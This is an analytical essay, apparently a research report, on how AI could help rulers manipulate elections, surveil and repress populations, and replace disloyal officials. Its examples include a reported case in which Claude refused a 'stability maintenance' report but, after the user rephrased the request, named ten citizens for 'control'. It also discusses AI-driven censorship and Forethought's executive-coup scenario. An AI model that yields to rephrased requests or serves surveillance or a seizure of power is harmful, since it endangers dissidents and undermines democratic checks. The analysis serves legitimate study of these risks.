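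AI can already draft election lawsuits in bulk. The State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin reports that American courts are seeing more suits that challenge a voting rule before anyone has voted, on the theory that the rule makes fraud more likely and so dilutes legal votes. Precedents on such claims are sparse and often conflict, so good legal research could help. Forethought expects that exclusive access to advanced AI would help people find legal weak points in constitutional safeguards.

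A judge who already wants to help needs only a respectable argument, which a competent lawyer or existing AI could write. The best case for thinking that intelligence matters on this route is that a brilliant argument might win over an independent judge where an ordinary argument would fail. But that judge will also hear the other side's lawyers, who can use AI as well.

### Counting on paper

AI that is very good at finding software flaws could threaten any count that exists only in software. Paper ballots give officials something to check the software against. In Colorado's risk-limiting audits, teams from both parties compare randomly chosen ballots with the machine's record of each one.

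If voting machines report that a candidate won by 2% of the votes when the candidate did not win, they must have misrecorded at least 1% of the ballots, because switching one vote changes the margin by two. If auditors check n randomly chosen paper ballots, the chance that they find no error is at most about 0.99^n, which is 5% for 300 ballots and 1% for 460. This limit does not depend on the attacker's skill, so even a superhuman AI would have to alter the paper ballots or control which ones the auditors pick to improve its odds.

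But auditors need to check many more ballots when the margin is narrow. If the reported margin is 0.2%, misrecording one ballot in a thousand could be enough to change the winner, and a sample of 300 ballots would show no error 74% of the time. Auditors would need about 3,000 ballots to reduce that to 5%. Boulder's Republicans complained that the audit covered only races with wide margins. An audit of a lopsided race does provide little evidence about the accuracy of a close one, though this doesn't show that anything went wrong.

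Altering an election's paper records takes many people. If a manipulator had to corrupt 500 polling stations with five workers each, 2,500 people would know. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the plot, it would have an 8% chance of staying hidden, and party observers would lower that further. AI can't replace the poll workers, because they handle paper in front of witnesses. Germany's Constitutional Court gave observers unusual weight in 2009, when it ruled against the voting machines then in use, because ordinary citizens could not check the count without technical knowledge.

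AI could still disrupt an election by attacking registration databases or the systems that report results. The resulting delay and confusion might help someone discredit the outcome, though the ballots would remain for a recount.

Paper voting records can help overturn a fraudulent result only if people with the power to act on them are prepared to do so. In Venezuela in July 2024, the electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner and never published results by polling station. Opposition witnesses had collected printed tallies from more than 80% of the voting machines, and these showed Edmundo González winning about two-thirds of the vote. The government called the tallies forgeries, the supreme court upheld Maduro's victory, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Most independent analysts believe the tallies are genuine. If they are, the fraud was crude, and it worked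 because the council, the court and the army all kept supporting Maduro.

### If AI took over the office

Replacing election staff with AI would prevent some honest mistakes. A system with access to Boone County's paperwork could have found the naturalised voter's form in seconds. But replacing staff would also remove people who might object. An AI registrar built to obey any request with the right credentials would have sent Georgia's list to Washington the same afternoon, before any judge had ruled.

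A disclosure that reached the Office of Senator Padilla (2026) illustrates both effects. An anonymous whistleblower alleges that immigration officers had to investigate 40 supposed unlawful voters a day, or about one every 12 minutes, using data of doubtful origin. The allegation is unverified. If it is true, the need for human investigators both slowed the project and led to its exposure. AI could have handled all the cases at once, without investigators who might object.

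An AI system might be harder to pressure than a frightened clerk if it were built to put election law above its superiors' instructions and to keep records that outsiders could read. The United States has roughly 10,000 election jurisdictions, and a manipulator now has to win over or defeat the officials in each one. But if every jurisdiction bought the same system, whoever controlled its instructions could change practice everywhere at once. The manipulator would also need the law to let the system certify results, since statutes generally require a named person to do so.

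### The level of AI and the people in the way

No stage of this route requires roughly human-level AI, and most need nothing beyond existing software. More capable systems would make challenges and lawsuits cheaper, but officials in Liberia and Venezuela manipulated election administration without them. Elsewhere, people with the authority to refuse blocked both activists who had data-matching software and a federal department that filed 26 lawsuits.

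The main obstacle to manipulating election administration is that officials, judges and observers can refuse to cooperate. This obstacle is weakest where one party already controls the electoral commission and the highest court, and there AI gives the manipulator little they don't already have.

This conclusion would change if election offices let an AI system cancel registrations or declare results without the approval of a named person who is free to refuse, or if they stopped keeping paper ballots that outsiders can audit. Both changes would appear in election statutes and procurement contracts. For voter rolls, an earlier sign is what share of cancellations staff actually review and how often they overrule the software.

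## Staying in power through surveillance and repression

A ruler who controls the vote count still has to deal with people who believe they were cheated. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, protests broke out across the country, and the government said it had arrested more than 2,000 people. But mass arrests come late and take a lot of resources, so an incumbent who wants to stay in power for decades would rather stop opponents from organising at all.

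To stay in power through surveillance and repression, a government has to collect information about people, read it, identify those who might cause trouble, and act against them before they do. Minxin Pei, a political scientist whom Cheung (2024) interviewed about China, calls this "preventive repression", as opposed to cracking down afterward. AI has made reading the information very cheap, but the other steps depend much more on access, evidence and police than on AI.

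### What the Stasi needed

East Germany's State Security Service, the Stasi, shows how much labour surveillance took before computers could analyse text. *The Lives of Others* (Jedlitschka, 2012) reports that the Stasi had 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. That was one for every 180 citizens, while the Soviet KGB had one for every 595 in 1990. Another 189,000 people were unofficial informants, about one in every 87 citizens. The Stasi's central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans.

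DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports from a study of the files that most Stasi informants acted out of political conviction. Money played only a minor role and blackmail was rare. The Stasi therefore depended on a large number of people who believed in the regime, which many governments could not find today. Software that reads messages could reduce that dependence, but it can't easily replace the informants who attended private meetings or the officers who secretly interfered in opponents' lives to demoralise them.

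Collecting information used to be slow as well. Most East German households had no telephone, and Stasi staff opened letters by hand. Now a government can get much of what it wants from phone companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for Mali's state intelligence service that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used the AI model to do most of the engineering. That person didn't need a large team, but the platform still depended on the state's power to make the phone companies give it access.

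### The price of reading everything

Suppose a government wants to read everything its people write or say on the phone. If 16 million people each produce 10,000 words a day, which is probably an overestimate, that comes to 160 billion words a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so the job would take 1.3 million readers, about 15 times the Stasi's entire staff.

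Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The 160 billion words make about 210 billion tokens, so reading them would cost $21,000 a day at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million tokens. The table repeats the calculation with October 2026 prices for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as listed in Puter's *DeepSeek API Pricing* (2026).

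| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | $0.10 | $21,000 | $7.7 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $31,500 | $11.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $63,000 | $23 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 | $277,000 | $101 million |

Writing costs more per token than reading, but the government would need far less of it. Writing a 50-token note on every person every day would add about $1,000 a day with V4.1 Flash at peak prices. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are no longer the strongest American models, cost 17 to 25 times as much per token as V4.1 Flash. Even with those models, the total would be at most about $575 million a year, less than a third of the cost of 91,000 employees at $20,000 each.

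The calculation leaves out transcribing calls, storing the results and, above all, obtaining the text. End-to-end encryption hides the content of messages from phone companies, so the government may learn only who contacted whom. The Malian platform flagged people who used encryption, so taking precautions can itself attract attention. Still, reading is now so cheap that cost would rarely stop a government that has the text.

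### Finding a thousand plotters

It is much harder to tell from a message whether its author is dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of the 16 million people are plotting against the government, and an AI test flags 99% of the plotters and clears 99% of everyone else. The test flags 990 plotters and about 160,000 innocent people, so only 0.6% of the people it flags are plotters.

The table varies the specificity and the number of people the government is looking for, and keeps the sensitivity at 99%.

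| Target group | Specificity | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 plotters | 99% | 160,000 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 plotters | 99.9% | 16,000 | 6% |
| 1,000 plotters | 99.99% | 1,600 | 38% |
| 500,000 critics | 99% | 155,000 | 76% |

Plotters, like noncitizens on the voter rolls, are so rare that a test for them flags more innocent people than plotters. For half of the people it flags to be plotters, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 16,000. The same test is fairly good at listing critics, who are more common.

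More capable AI would make fewer mistakes, but people's messages may not contain the evidence needed to identify plotters. Plotters who only talk in person leave little to read, and an angry joke can look much like a threat. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share of flags that are correct from 0.6% to 38% if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But a second model that read the same messages would probably misjudge many of the same people. Independent evidence usually comes from a search, an informant or an interrogation, all of which require people.

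Repeating the test makes the list longer. If it ran every day and its mistakes were independent from day to day, it would flag 97% of innocent people at least once in a year. In practice it would keep flagging many of the same people, so the figure would be lower.

A large security service could still work through 161,000 names. If each case took one officer a week, the Stasi's 91,000 employees would have finished in under two weeks, while a force of 2,000 investigators would need about a year and a half. Using AI to do the reading may therefore help most where the government already has many investigators, which is surprising for a labour-saving technology. AI could also do some of the desk work on each case, but only with the information it can access.

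### Why false alarms matter less for intimidation

A test can be nearly useless for deciding whom to arrest and still be a strong deterrent. The police want to know how likely a flagged person is to be a plotter, while someone thinking of joining a plot wants to know how likely a plotter is to be flagged. In the example, joining raises the risk of being flagged from 1% to 99%. Even if the police followed up only one flag in ten, chosen at random, joining would raise the risk of being investigated from 0.1% to 9.9%, which is enough to put many people off.

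False alarms can even add to the fear, because innocent people who get a visit from the police tell their friends. Jedlitschka thinks the myth of an all-powerful and ever-present Stasi was the crucial element of power in East Germany. People could only guess how much the Stasi really knew.

Intimidation stops working if punishment becomes almost random, since people then gain little by staying out of trouble. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) cites research finding that targeted repression deters people better than indiscriminate repression, which can provoke a mass backlash. A government that arrested all 161,000 people on the list would be repressing almost indiscriminately. Summoning a few thousand for a warning would take far less effort and might frighten nearly as many people.

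Governments have used crude AI systems. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, at ten stages from the original idea to current use. It found that a system does not need a highly capable model to enable authoritarian practices. The features that mattered included linked government databases, gaps in regulation and users who ignored the safeguards, and they appeared in democracies as well as autocracies.

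Police in Xinjiang, China, use a data platform that the government justifies on security grounds. Advanced cameras supply some of the data, but investigative reports found that simple rules determine whom the police detain, using records such as a donation to a mosque. Such rules are a poor way to find violent people, but they are adequate for detaining and frightening members of an ethnic group. Moscow introduced face recognition in its metro as a convenient way to pay. By 2022, police had used the system to identify and detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, and former protesters also reported arrests before major holidays.

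Human review does not reliably correct AI systems' errors. Israel's Lavender system recommended military targets in Gaza with an error margin of about 10%. The army says analysts check each target against the law and army directives, but investigative reports describe checks that took 20 seconds. Amsterdam, by contrast, abandoned a welfare-fraud system after audits showed bias.

Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation and focused on features that enable repression, leaving those that restrain it for later work. Their comparison is good evidence that weak AI can be enough for repression. It can't show how much more a government could do with better AI, because none of the six cases lets us compare the two.

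### Unrest and arrests in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best statistical evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces protest. It combines records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture (an administrative area below the province).

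Police buy this AI where they expect trouble, so comparing protest in places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Some weather conditions make protest more likely on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. These conditions increased unrest less in prefectures whose police had already bought a lot of AI. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of AI cut the effect of the weather by a quarter, and the same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone did not reduce the effect. AI bought by other parts of local government did not reduce it either, which suggests that the result isn't just a sign of well-run prefectures.

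The size of the effect is uncertain, and in two of the four versions of the main analysis it is significant only at the 10% level. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. But the finding matters for how capable the AI must be, because the systems police bought in those years could do little besides recognise faces.

Xu studied an earlier stage of the same build-up, the Golden Shield Project, which gave Chinese police population databases, internet monitoring and later street cameras. A dictator who can't tell radical opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to win general support, for example through welfare, so that the mildly unhappy don't join the radicals. Political scientists call this co-optation. Xu argues that once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than co-optation.

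Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare them. Those that finished the first phase early spent between 4% and 12% more on public security, depending on the method, and their welfare spending grew more slowly. In counties that piloted the cameras, the number of known political prisoners nearly doubled, though from a very low average of 0.13 per county per year. These counties also had about 2% fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have, while any effects on education were too small to detect. By 2017 the gap in prisoners had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide.

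Surveillance thus seems to have given police more arrests to make, at least for several years. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, but that more of the new recruits worked at desks. The two findings are compatible because police who know where to go can make more arrests with fewer patrols.

### Language models in the security services

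Police can use facial recognition to identify who was in the street, and language models can do the paperwork that follows. Anthropic's threat report describes this in unusual detail. Between January and July 2026, the company found users linked to China, Iran and Mali who were using Claude for surveillance. One Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office that produced thousands of investigations a month. An Iranian unit analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report on "stability maintenance", but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean interrogation or close monitoring.

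None of this required the best available AI. The surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none of its stronger ones, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Klein said some blocked users moved to open models. The ban did not affect Mali's platform, which was already running on local models.

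These cases cover only what one company noticed among its own users, and some of the operations were small. One Chinese system processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, which a junior analyst could read in a morning. Its main advantage was that it could run with very little human involvement.

**Censorship.** The same system scored each article by political sensitivity and rewrote it in official language, such as replacing "Taiwan government" with "Taiwan authorities". Its output went into briefings for officials, but a censor could use the same scores to decide what to delete. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on leaked Chinese data that seemed intended for this purpose. The leak contained about 133,000 examples of text for a language model to check, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. One passage used the saying "when the tree falls,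 the monkeys scatter". A language model can recognise this as a remark about losing power, which a filter for banned words would miss. Nobody has established who built the system the data belonged to or how widely it was used.

Errors matter much less in censorship than in policing. If people write 100 million posts a day and a filter wrongly deletes 1% of the harmless ones, nearly a million posts disappear. This will annoy the people who wrote them, but no officer has to investigate the deleted posts. Of all the work in this route, censorship is the closest to something existing AI could do almost alone, if the government controls the platforms.

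**Repression across borders.** Governments that want to monitor exiles have needed people who speak the exiles' languages. A Chinese-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria in the local dialect and try to recruit them as informants on Uyghur armed groups. A Chinese security bureau asked for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on AI companies to help curb such misuse. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they also observe that Anthropic's evidence does not show that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks. In earlier interviews, they found that digital threats alone make exiles afraid and lead them to censor themselves.

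Threats against people abroad often still depend on people in the home country. The operator in the Syrian case looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang, and those relatives give China leverage only because its security services can reach them.

### Protest under heavy surveillance

The Stasi had more staff per head of population than the KGB, but it could not save the East German regime. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Thousands of police and soldiers stood ready, but the authorities decided not to stop the march. The Stasi knew who the opposition leaders were, but this did not show the authorities how to deal with a crowd of that size. By January 1990 the government had to dissolve the Stasi.

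China had far better technology in November 2022, when people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against Covid restrictions. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although the spread of the virus had also made them very hard to maintain.

A large crowd protects its members because the police can only arrest so many people at once. If they can arrest 1,000 in a night, each of 2,000 marchers faces a 50% risk of arrest, but each of 70,000 faces only 1.4%. Facial recognition and phone records weaken this protection by letting the police arrest people later, as they did after the 2022 protests. But the ruler still has to survive the first few weeks, and if the protest succeeds, the later arrests may never happen.

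Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), argue that surveillance in China makes people more compliant, but that the effect fades as they get used to it and reconsider how risky disobedience is. This would fit Xu's finding that the gap in arrests closed by 2017, though Xu's data can't confirm it.

The research findings are inconsistent. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, attributes this partly to studies that lump different technologies together. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves or move elsewhere, while systems that identify individuals allow the authorities to intervene. That distinction may help explain why Beraja and colleagues found no effect from cameras alone.

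In a survey experiment with more than 500 Chinese students, *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) found that digital and in-person surveillance both deter people from taking part in politics, but that digital surveillance does less damage to their trust in each other and in the regime. If that holds outside universities, a ruler who replaced informants with software could frighten people about as much and anger them less.

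### Who makes the arrests

Pei argues that political control in China depends less on facial recognition than on the people the party can mobilise. In *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied four communities during the Covid pandemic, when officials relied heavily on health codes, which showed on a phone app whether a person could move around freely. They warn that focusing on the central state's capacity misses important differences in how grassroots authorities carried out surveillance. In *Outsourcing Repression*, Ong describes how Chinese authorities also used people outside the state, such as street gangs and local go-betweens, to clear people off land and out of their homes.

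Software can restrict protesters' movements, but it can't physically break up a protest. In 2022, after several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings, customers planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Local officials turned the Covid health codes of more than 1,300 of them red, which barred them from public transport and most buildings. This took a few officials and a database, with little or no AI. After an outcry, the city punished five officials. In July about a thousand customers protested anyway, and men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away.

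Software can thus impose some penalties without an arrest, such as freezing a bank account or blocking a train ticket. These can be enough to keep a cautious person at home. They work less well against people who have already lost their savings, and they don't remove a crowd from a square. That takes people, as does running prisons. Holding the 161,000 people in the earlier example would take about 32,000 guards at one guard for every five prisoners.

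AI replaces the clerks and analysts, who might have leaked files or warned a neighbour, but not the officers who make arrests. The officers can still refuse, at least until armed machines can replace them. As in Seoul, they need not refuse openly. If they arrive late or warn people in advance, even an accurate list of people to arrest is much less useful.

### The level of AI that repression needs

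Existing models are good enough to read a population's messages, censor what it publishes and list its open critics. Roughly human-level AI could also do the desk work of investigating each critic at low cost. Finding a few careful plotters is much harder, and even superhuman AI could fail if they left no usable evidence. Surveillance of the public also does little to protect rulers from their own allies.

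To stay in power through repression, a government mainly needs enough people who will keep arresting, guarding and intimidating others for years. If it already has them, it can use today's AI to direct them better. Without them, it can still frighten many people, but it has few ways to control a large crowd that stops being afraid.

The verdict would change if a government could punish most opponents without sending anyone to their door. The sign would be a single system that controls payments, travel and phone service and can cut people off without a named official's approval. Such a system would show up in regulations and procurement contracts. The verdict would also change if a country under heavy surveillance cut its police, guards and informants substantially for several years and unrest did not rise. Beraja and colleagues' finding on police hiring is suggestive evidence of this, but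 it covers only the first year after a purchase.

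## Staying in power through control of officials and allies

Alfredo Stroessner had the public watched, but one of his own generals overthrew him. A ruler has to keep the loyalty of the allies who command troops, run ministries or sit as judges, or find a way to govern without them. AI matters here mainly because it might make governing without them possible.

### Entrenchment by legal means

Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) describes "executive aggrandisement", in which an elected leader weakens the checks on the office one after another, usually through new laws or court rulings, without openly breaking with the constitution. Bermeo argues that this has become more common while classic coups have become rarer. *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, describes what it often leads to, a system in which the opposition can still win elections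 but the incumbent abuses the state so heavily that the contest is unfair. Tax inspectors, for example, investigate the opposition's donors but not the governing party's.

Pousadela (2026), in *The Legal Path to Autocracy*, collects recent examples. In El Salvador, Nayib Bukele's party used its supermajority to purge the constitutional court, and the new judges reinterpreted a ban on consecutive terms so that he could run again in 2024. The legislature abolished term limits in 2025. Côte d'Ivoire's Constitutional Council accepted President Alassane Ouattara's argument that a new constitution had reset his term count, and it struck several challengers off the 2025 ballot. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega jailed every viable challenger before the 2021 election. Pousadela, a critic of all these governments, points out that the African Union can suspend a country after a military takeover, while presidents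 who rewrote the rules have so far faced no penalty.

### Zimbabwe's amendment

Zimbabwe is a good baseline for what a ruler can do with ordinary methods. President Emmerson Mnangagwa, who took over after a military coup in 2017, was due to leave office in 2028, at the end of his second five-year term. In February 2026 the government published a constitutional amendment, which it presented as a technical reform of electoral cycles (Hofisi, *Executive Consolidation by Constitutional Disruption*). Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that by March the authorities had intensified a crackdown on the amendment's critics. The Senate passed it by 75 votes to 4 and the National Assembly by 226 to 41 (The Zimbabwean, *Mnangagwa signs law extending his rule to 2030, scrapping direct presidential vote*, 2026). Mnangagwa signed it on 7 July, extending his rule to 2030 and ending the direct presidential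 vote.

The amendment lengthens presidential and parliamentary terms to seven years, so Mnangagwa and the current parliament stay until 2030. It also lets parliament choose the president, which voters used to do directly. The human rights lawyer Doug Coltart warned that lawmakers might now keep extending their own terms without facing an election. Supporters argue that parliament could make these changes by itself because the two-term limit still stands, according to ABC News' *Zimbabwe's 83-year-old president signs law to delay elections*.

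The courts could still undo it. Zamchiya (2026), in *An early window into today’s Con Court*, explains that any change to the constitution's Declaration of Rights requires a referendum, and that the Declaration protects the right to vote for "any elective public office". The government says it amended only section 92, on how the country elects its president, not the Declaration. The challengers reply that citizens lose a protected right either way. They also cite a rule that an extension of a term limit may not benefit people already in office. In June the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge by six war veterans on procedural grounds, in effect telling them to start in a lower court (*ConCourt dismisses war veterans’ CAB3 challenge, lawyer heads to High Court*, The Zimbabwean, 2026). By 25 November the court had reserved judgment in two cases and was due to hear two more.

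AI could have drafted the amendment and the government's court papers, but a governing party has plenty of lawyers to do that. Mnangagwa needed 301 legislators to vote yes, and now needs the judges to accept the result. Some of the resistance has come from veterans of the 1970s liberation war, on which the ruling party bases its claim to govern.

### Who removes dictators

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, examined how authoritarian leaders lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths and constitutional departures such as losing an election. The manner of exit was clear for 303 of the remaining 316 leaders.

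| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders removed the leader | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. The total therefore includes the removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, when his party colleagues replaced him with Leonid Brezhnev.

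Since the Cold War, the danger to autocrats has shifted somewhat from coups to revolts. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends Svolik's data to 2012, reports that the share of autocrats who fell to revolts rose from 4% to 12%, while the share who fell to coups dropped from as much as half in the 1960s and 1970s to less than 10%. These percentages probably cover all departures, including peaceful ones, so they aren't directly comparable with Svolik's. In *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz say that Western governments' changed priorities almost certainly contributed to the fall in coups. The recent run of coups in Africa suggests that the decline was not permanent.

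Svolik also distinguishes contested autocrats, who share power with allies who could still remove them, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer pose a credible threat. Established autocrats tend to last. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for about half a century, and Stalin ruled until he died of a stroke. Few autocrats become established, because they have to get away with several power grabs while their allies can still fight back. AI would matter here if it made those grabs easier.

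### The price of a coalition

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains why allies stay loyal. The selectorate is everyone with a potential say in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Its members back the ruler as long as they expect to do better than under a rival. The News' *The ways dictators exit* observes that autocrats survive by remaining useful to the people who guard them.

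A simplified version of the theory shows what AI would change. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend and needs a coalition of 100 people, drawn from a selectorate of 1,000. A rival can promise the coalition the whole billion for the first year, or $10 million each. But after winning, the rival no longer needs these particular people, so each has a one-in-ten chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. If people value next year's money at 90% of this year's, the ruler can match the rival's offer by paying each member about $1.1 million a year. That totals about $110 million a year, which leaves the ruler about $890 million to spend freely.

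The ruler has to spend a share (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S) of the revenue on the coalition, where W is the size of the coalition, S is the size of the selectorate and d is the value people put on next year's money relative to this year's.

If AI does the work of 80 coalition members, the ruler needs only 20. The rival can offer each of them $50 million, so the ruler has to pay each about $5.1 million, or $102 million in total. The saving is tiny because the coalition was already small. Shrinking a coalition from half the selectorate to a tenth would save more, cutting the cost from 18% of revenue to 11%.

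A smaller coalition may even be easier to turn against the ruler. If a plot needs half the coalition, shrinking the coalition from 100 people to 20 means a rival has to recruit 10 people instead of 50. If each recruit has a 1% chance of talking, the plot's chance of staying secret rises from 61% to 90%.

The protection AI gives a ruler depends on whom it obeys. If the AI staff obey whoever is president, a successful rival inherits a working government and owes favours to very few people. If they obey the ruler personally, the rival might take office and find that no ministry works, and potential defectors would know this beforehand. Personal loyalty is safer for the ruler but much harder to pass off as ordinary modernisation of the civil service.

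### Loyal or competent

*Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) gives one reason why rulers often appoint mediocre people to important jobs. A vizier is a close subordinate whom plotters might try to recruit. A competent vizier serves the ruler better but is also better at judging whether a plot would succeed, and so knows when treason would be worthwhile. A weak ruler may therefore prefer a less competent vizier. The political scientist Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first formal model of this trade-off.

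A ruler can be safer with a less competent vizier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of plots are strong enough to succeed with the vizier's help. For the vizier, joining a strong plot is worth 1, joining a weak one is worth −2, and staying loyal is worth 0, so the vizier should join only if the chance that the plot is strong exceeds two-thirds. When a vizier who judges plots correctly 90% of the time thinks a plot is strong, there is a 79% chance that it is, so the vizier should join. If the vizier is right only 60% of the time, that chance falls to 39%, and the vizier should stay loyal.

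An AI official could remove the trade-off between competence and loyalty. If the AI is competent and has no ambitions of its own, the ruler gets good work without relying on a capable person who might betray them. Kulveit and colleagues list this among the attractions of AI for governments, because AI systems that someone successfully controls don't build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction.

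But AI could also make mediocre officials more dangerous. An official who can ask an accurate forecasting system whether a plot would succeed no longer needs good judgment. AI has roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on public questions, though it would have much less information about a secret plot. A ruler could monitor what officials ask their AI, but that might only lead them to use a private one.

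Somebody also has to run the AI systems that replace officials. If that person can change what the systems do, the ruler now depends on one very powerful official instead of many. Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja are working on a model in which the dictator's right-hand man can try to become the dictator, and whoever administers an automated government would fit that role well. A ruler who understood the systems well enough to supervise them alone would avoid this problem, but few heads of state have the time or training.

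### Replacing allies while they can still object

AI might let a ruler reduce the number of people who could rebel, whereas replacing one minister with another leaves that number the same. Suppose a ruler has ten powerful allies, any five of whom could remove the ruler by acting together. If AI takes over the work of six, the remaining four are too few to remove the ruler.

The dangerous period for a ruler replacing allies with AI is when only some of them have been replaced. If each replacement has a 5% chance of provoking a rebellion, six replacements carry a 26% risk of at least one. At 15% each, the risk is 62%. Later replacements are probably riskier, because the remaining allies can see the pattern and know they are losing their chance to act. The closest evidence available is Erica De Bruin's finding that new presidential guards can provoke coup attempts. Generals who rebel against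 a rival guard might well rebel against an AI that does their job.

A ruler could try to use AI to hide that he is taking power from his allies. Svolik argues that committees and politburos with regular meetings stabilise dictatorships partly because they let allies see whether the ruler is taking more than the agreed share of power. Software can shift power less visibly than a decree. For example, an interior minister may keep the title and the office while an AI controlled by the president decides what the ministry does. But a minister usually notices when subordinates stop asking for instructions.

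### Which government work can AI do?

Governments have already tried AI on ordinary paperwork. Britain gave about 20,000 officials an AI assistant in late 2024, and in results published in 2025 they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial and found no solid evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. A more specialised British tool did better in 2025, sorting about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes much as human officials did.

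Handing decisions over to AI has gone less well. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the US government's cost-cutting team had used an AI tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs might cancel. The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It ran on cheap, outdated language models, so current ones would make fewer such mistakes.

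In September 2025 Albania announced an AI "minister", Diella, to oversee public procurement. The decree made the prime minister responsible for the system, so legal authority stayed with a person.

The evidence from 2026 is about checking and investigating people. The Chinese intelligence unit that used Claude could operate with far fewer analysts, while US citizenship checks still relied on county staff to catch mistakes.

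These cases, together with AI's record on office work in general, suggest the following division of labour. The judgments are rough.

| Work | What AI could do in late 2026 | What still takes a person |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, summaries and case files | Most of it, with spot checks | Answering for serious errors |
| Benefits and payroll | Routine cases, if connected to the payment system | Authorising payments and settling unusual cases |
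| Tax and regulatory enforcement | Examining every return and ranking suspicious ones | Visiting premises and ruling on disputed facts |
| Laws and lawsuits | Competent drafts in bulk | Voting, signing charges and giving judgment |
| Governing a province | Reports, budgets and schedules | Knowing whose promises are worth anything, and bargaining with them |
| Managing generals and party leaders | Keeping track of appointments and favours | Making promises and threats that they believe |

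More capable AI would take over more of the work in the middle column. That alone would not remove much from the right-hand column, because many of the jobs there depend on what the law allows or on whether people believe the speaker. A province's governor may also know that a certain landowner can bring 3,000 people to a rally and will expect a road in return. This isn't recorded in any file, but an AI that had attended the governor's meetings for five years might know it.

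**Selective enforcement.** AI would help an entrenched ruler most with work that is tedious and easy to check. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. Suppose an opposition party has 2,000 candidates, organisers and donors, and one in five has broken some rule on taxes, planning or campaign finance. A prosecutor's office that can examine 100 people a year would find about 20 offenders. If AI read all 2,000 files, it would find up to 400. Each case might be sound, but the prosecutions would still be an abuse of power because nobody had examined the governing party. Roughly human-level AI would be enough, because a lawyer can check each violation. The courts would still have to hear 400 cases, and an independent judge could ask why all the defendants belonged to one party.

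### Forethought's executive coup

In a scenario Forethought describes, an elected head of state goes further by bringing all frontier AI development under one agency and gaining sole access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. The table lists the steps, but the assessments of how capable the AI must be are not Forethought's.

| Step | How capable the AI must be | What else the step needs |
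|---|---|---|
| The leader centralises AI development, citing national security | No particular skill | Legal authority, and companies that comply |
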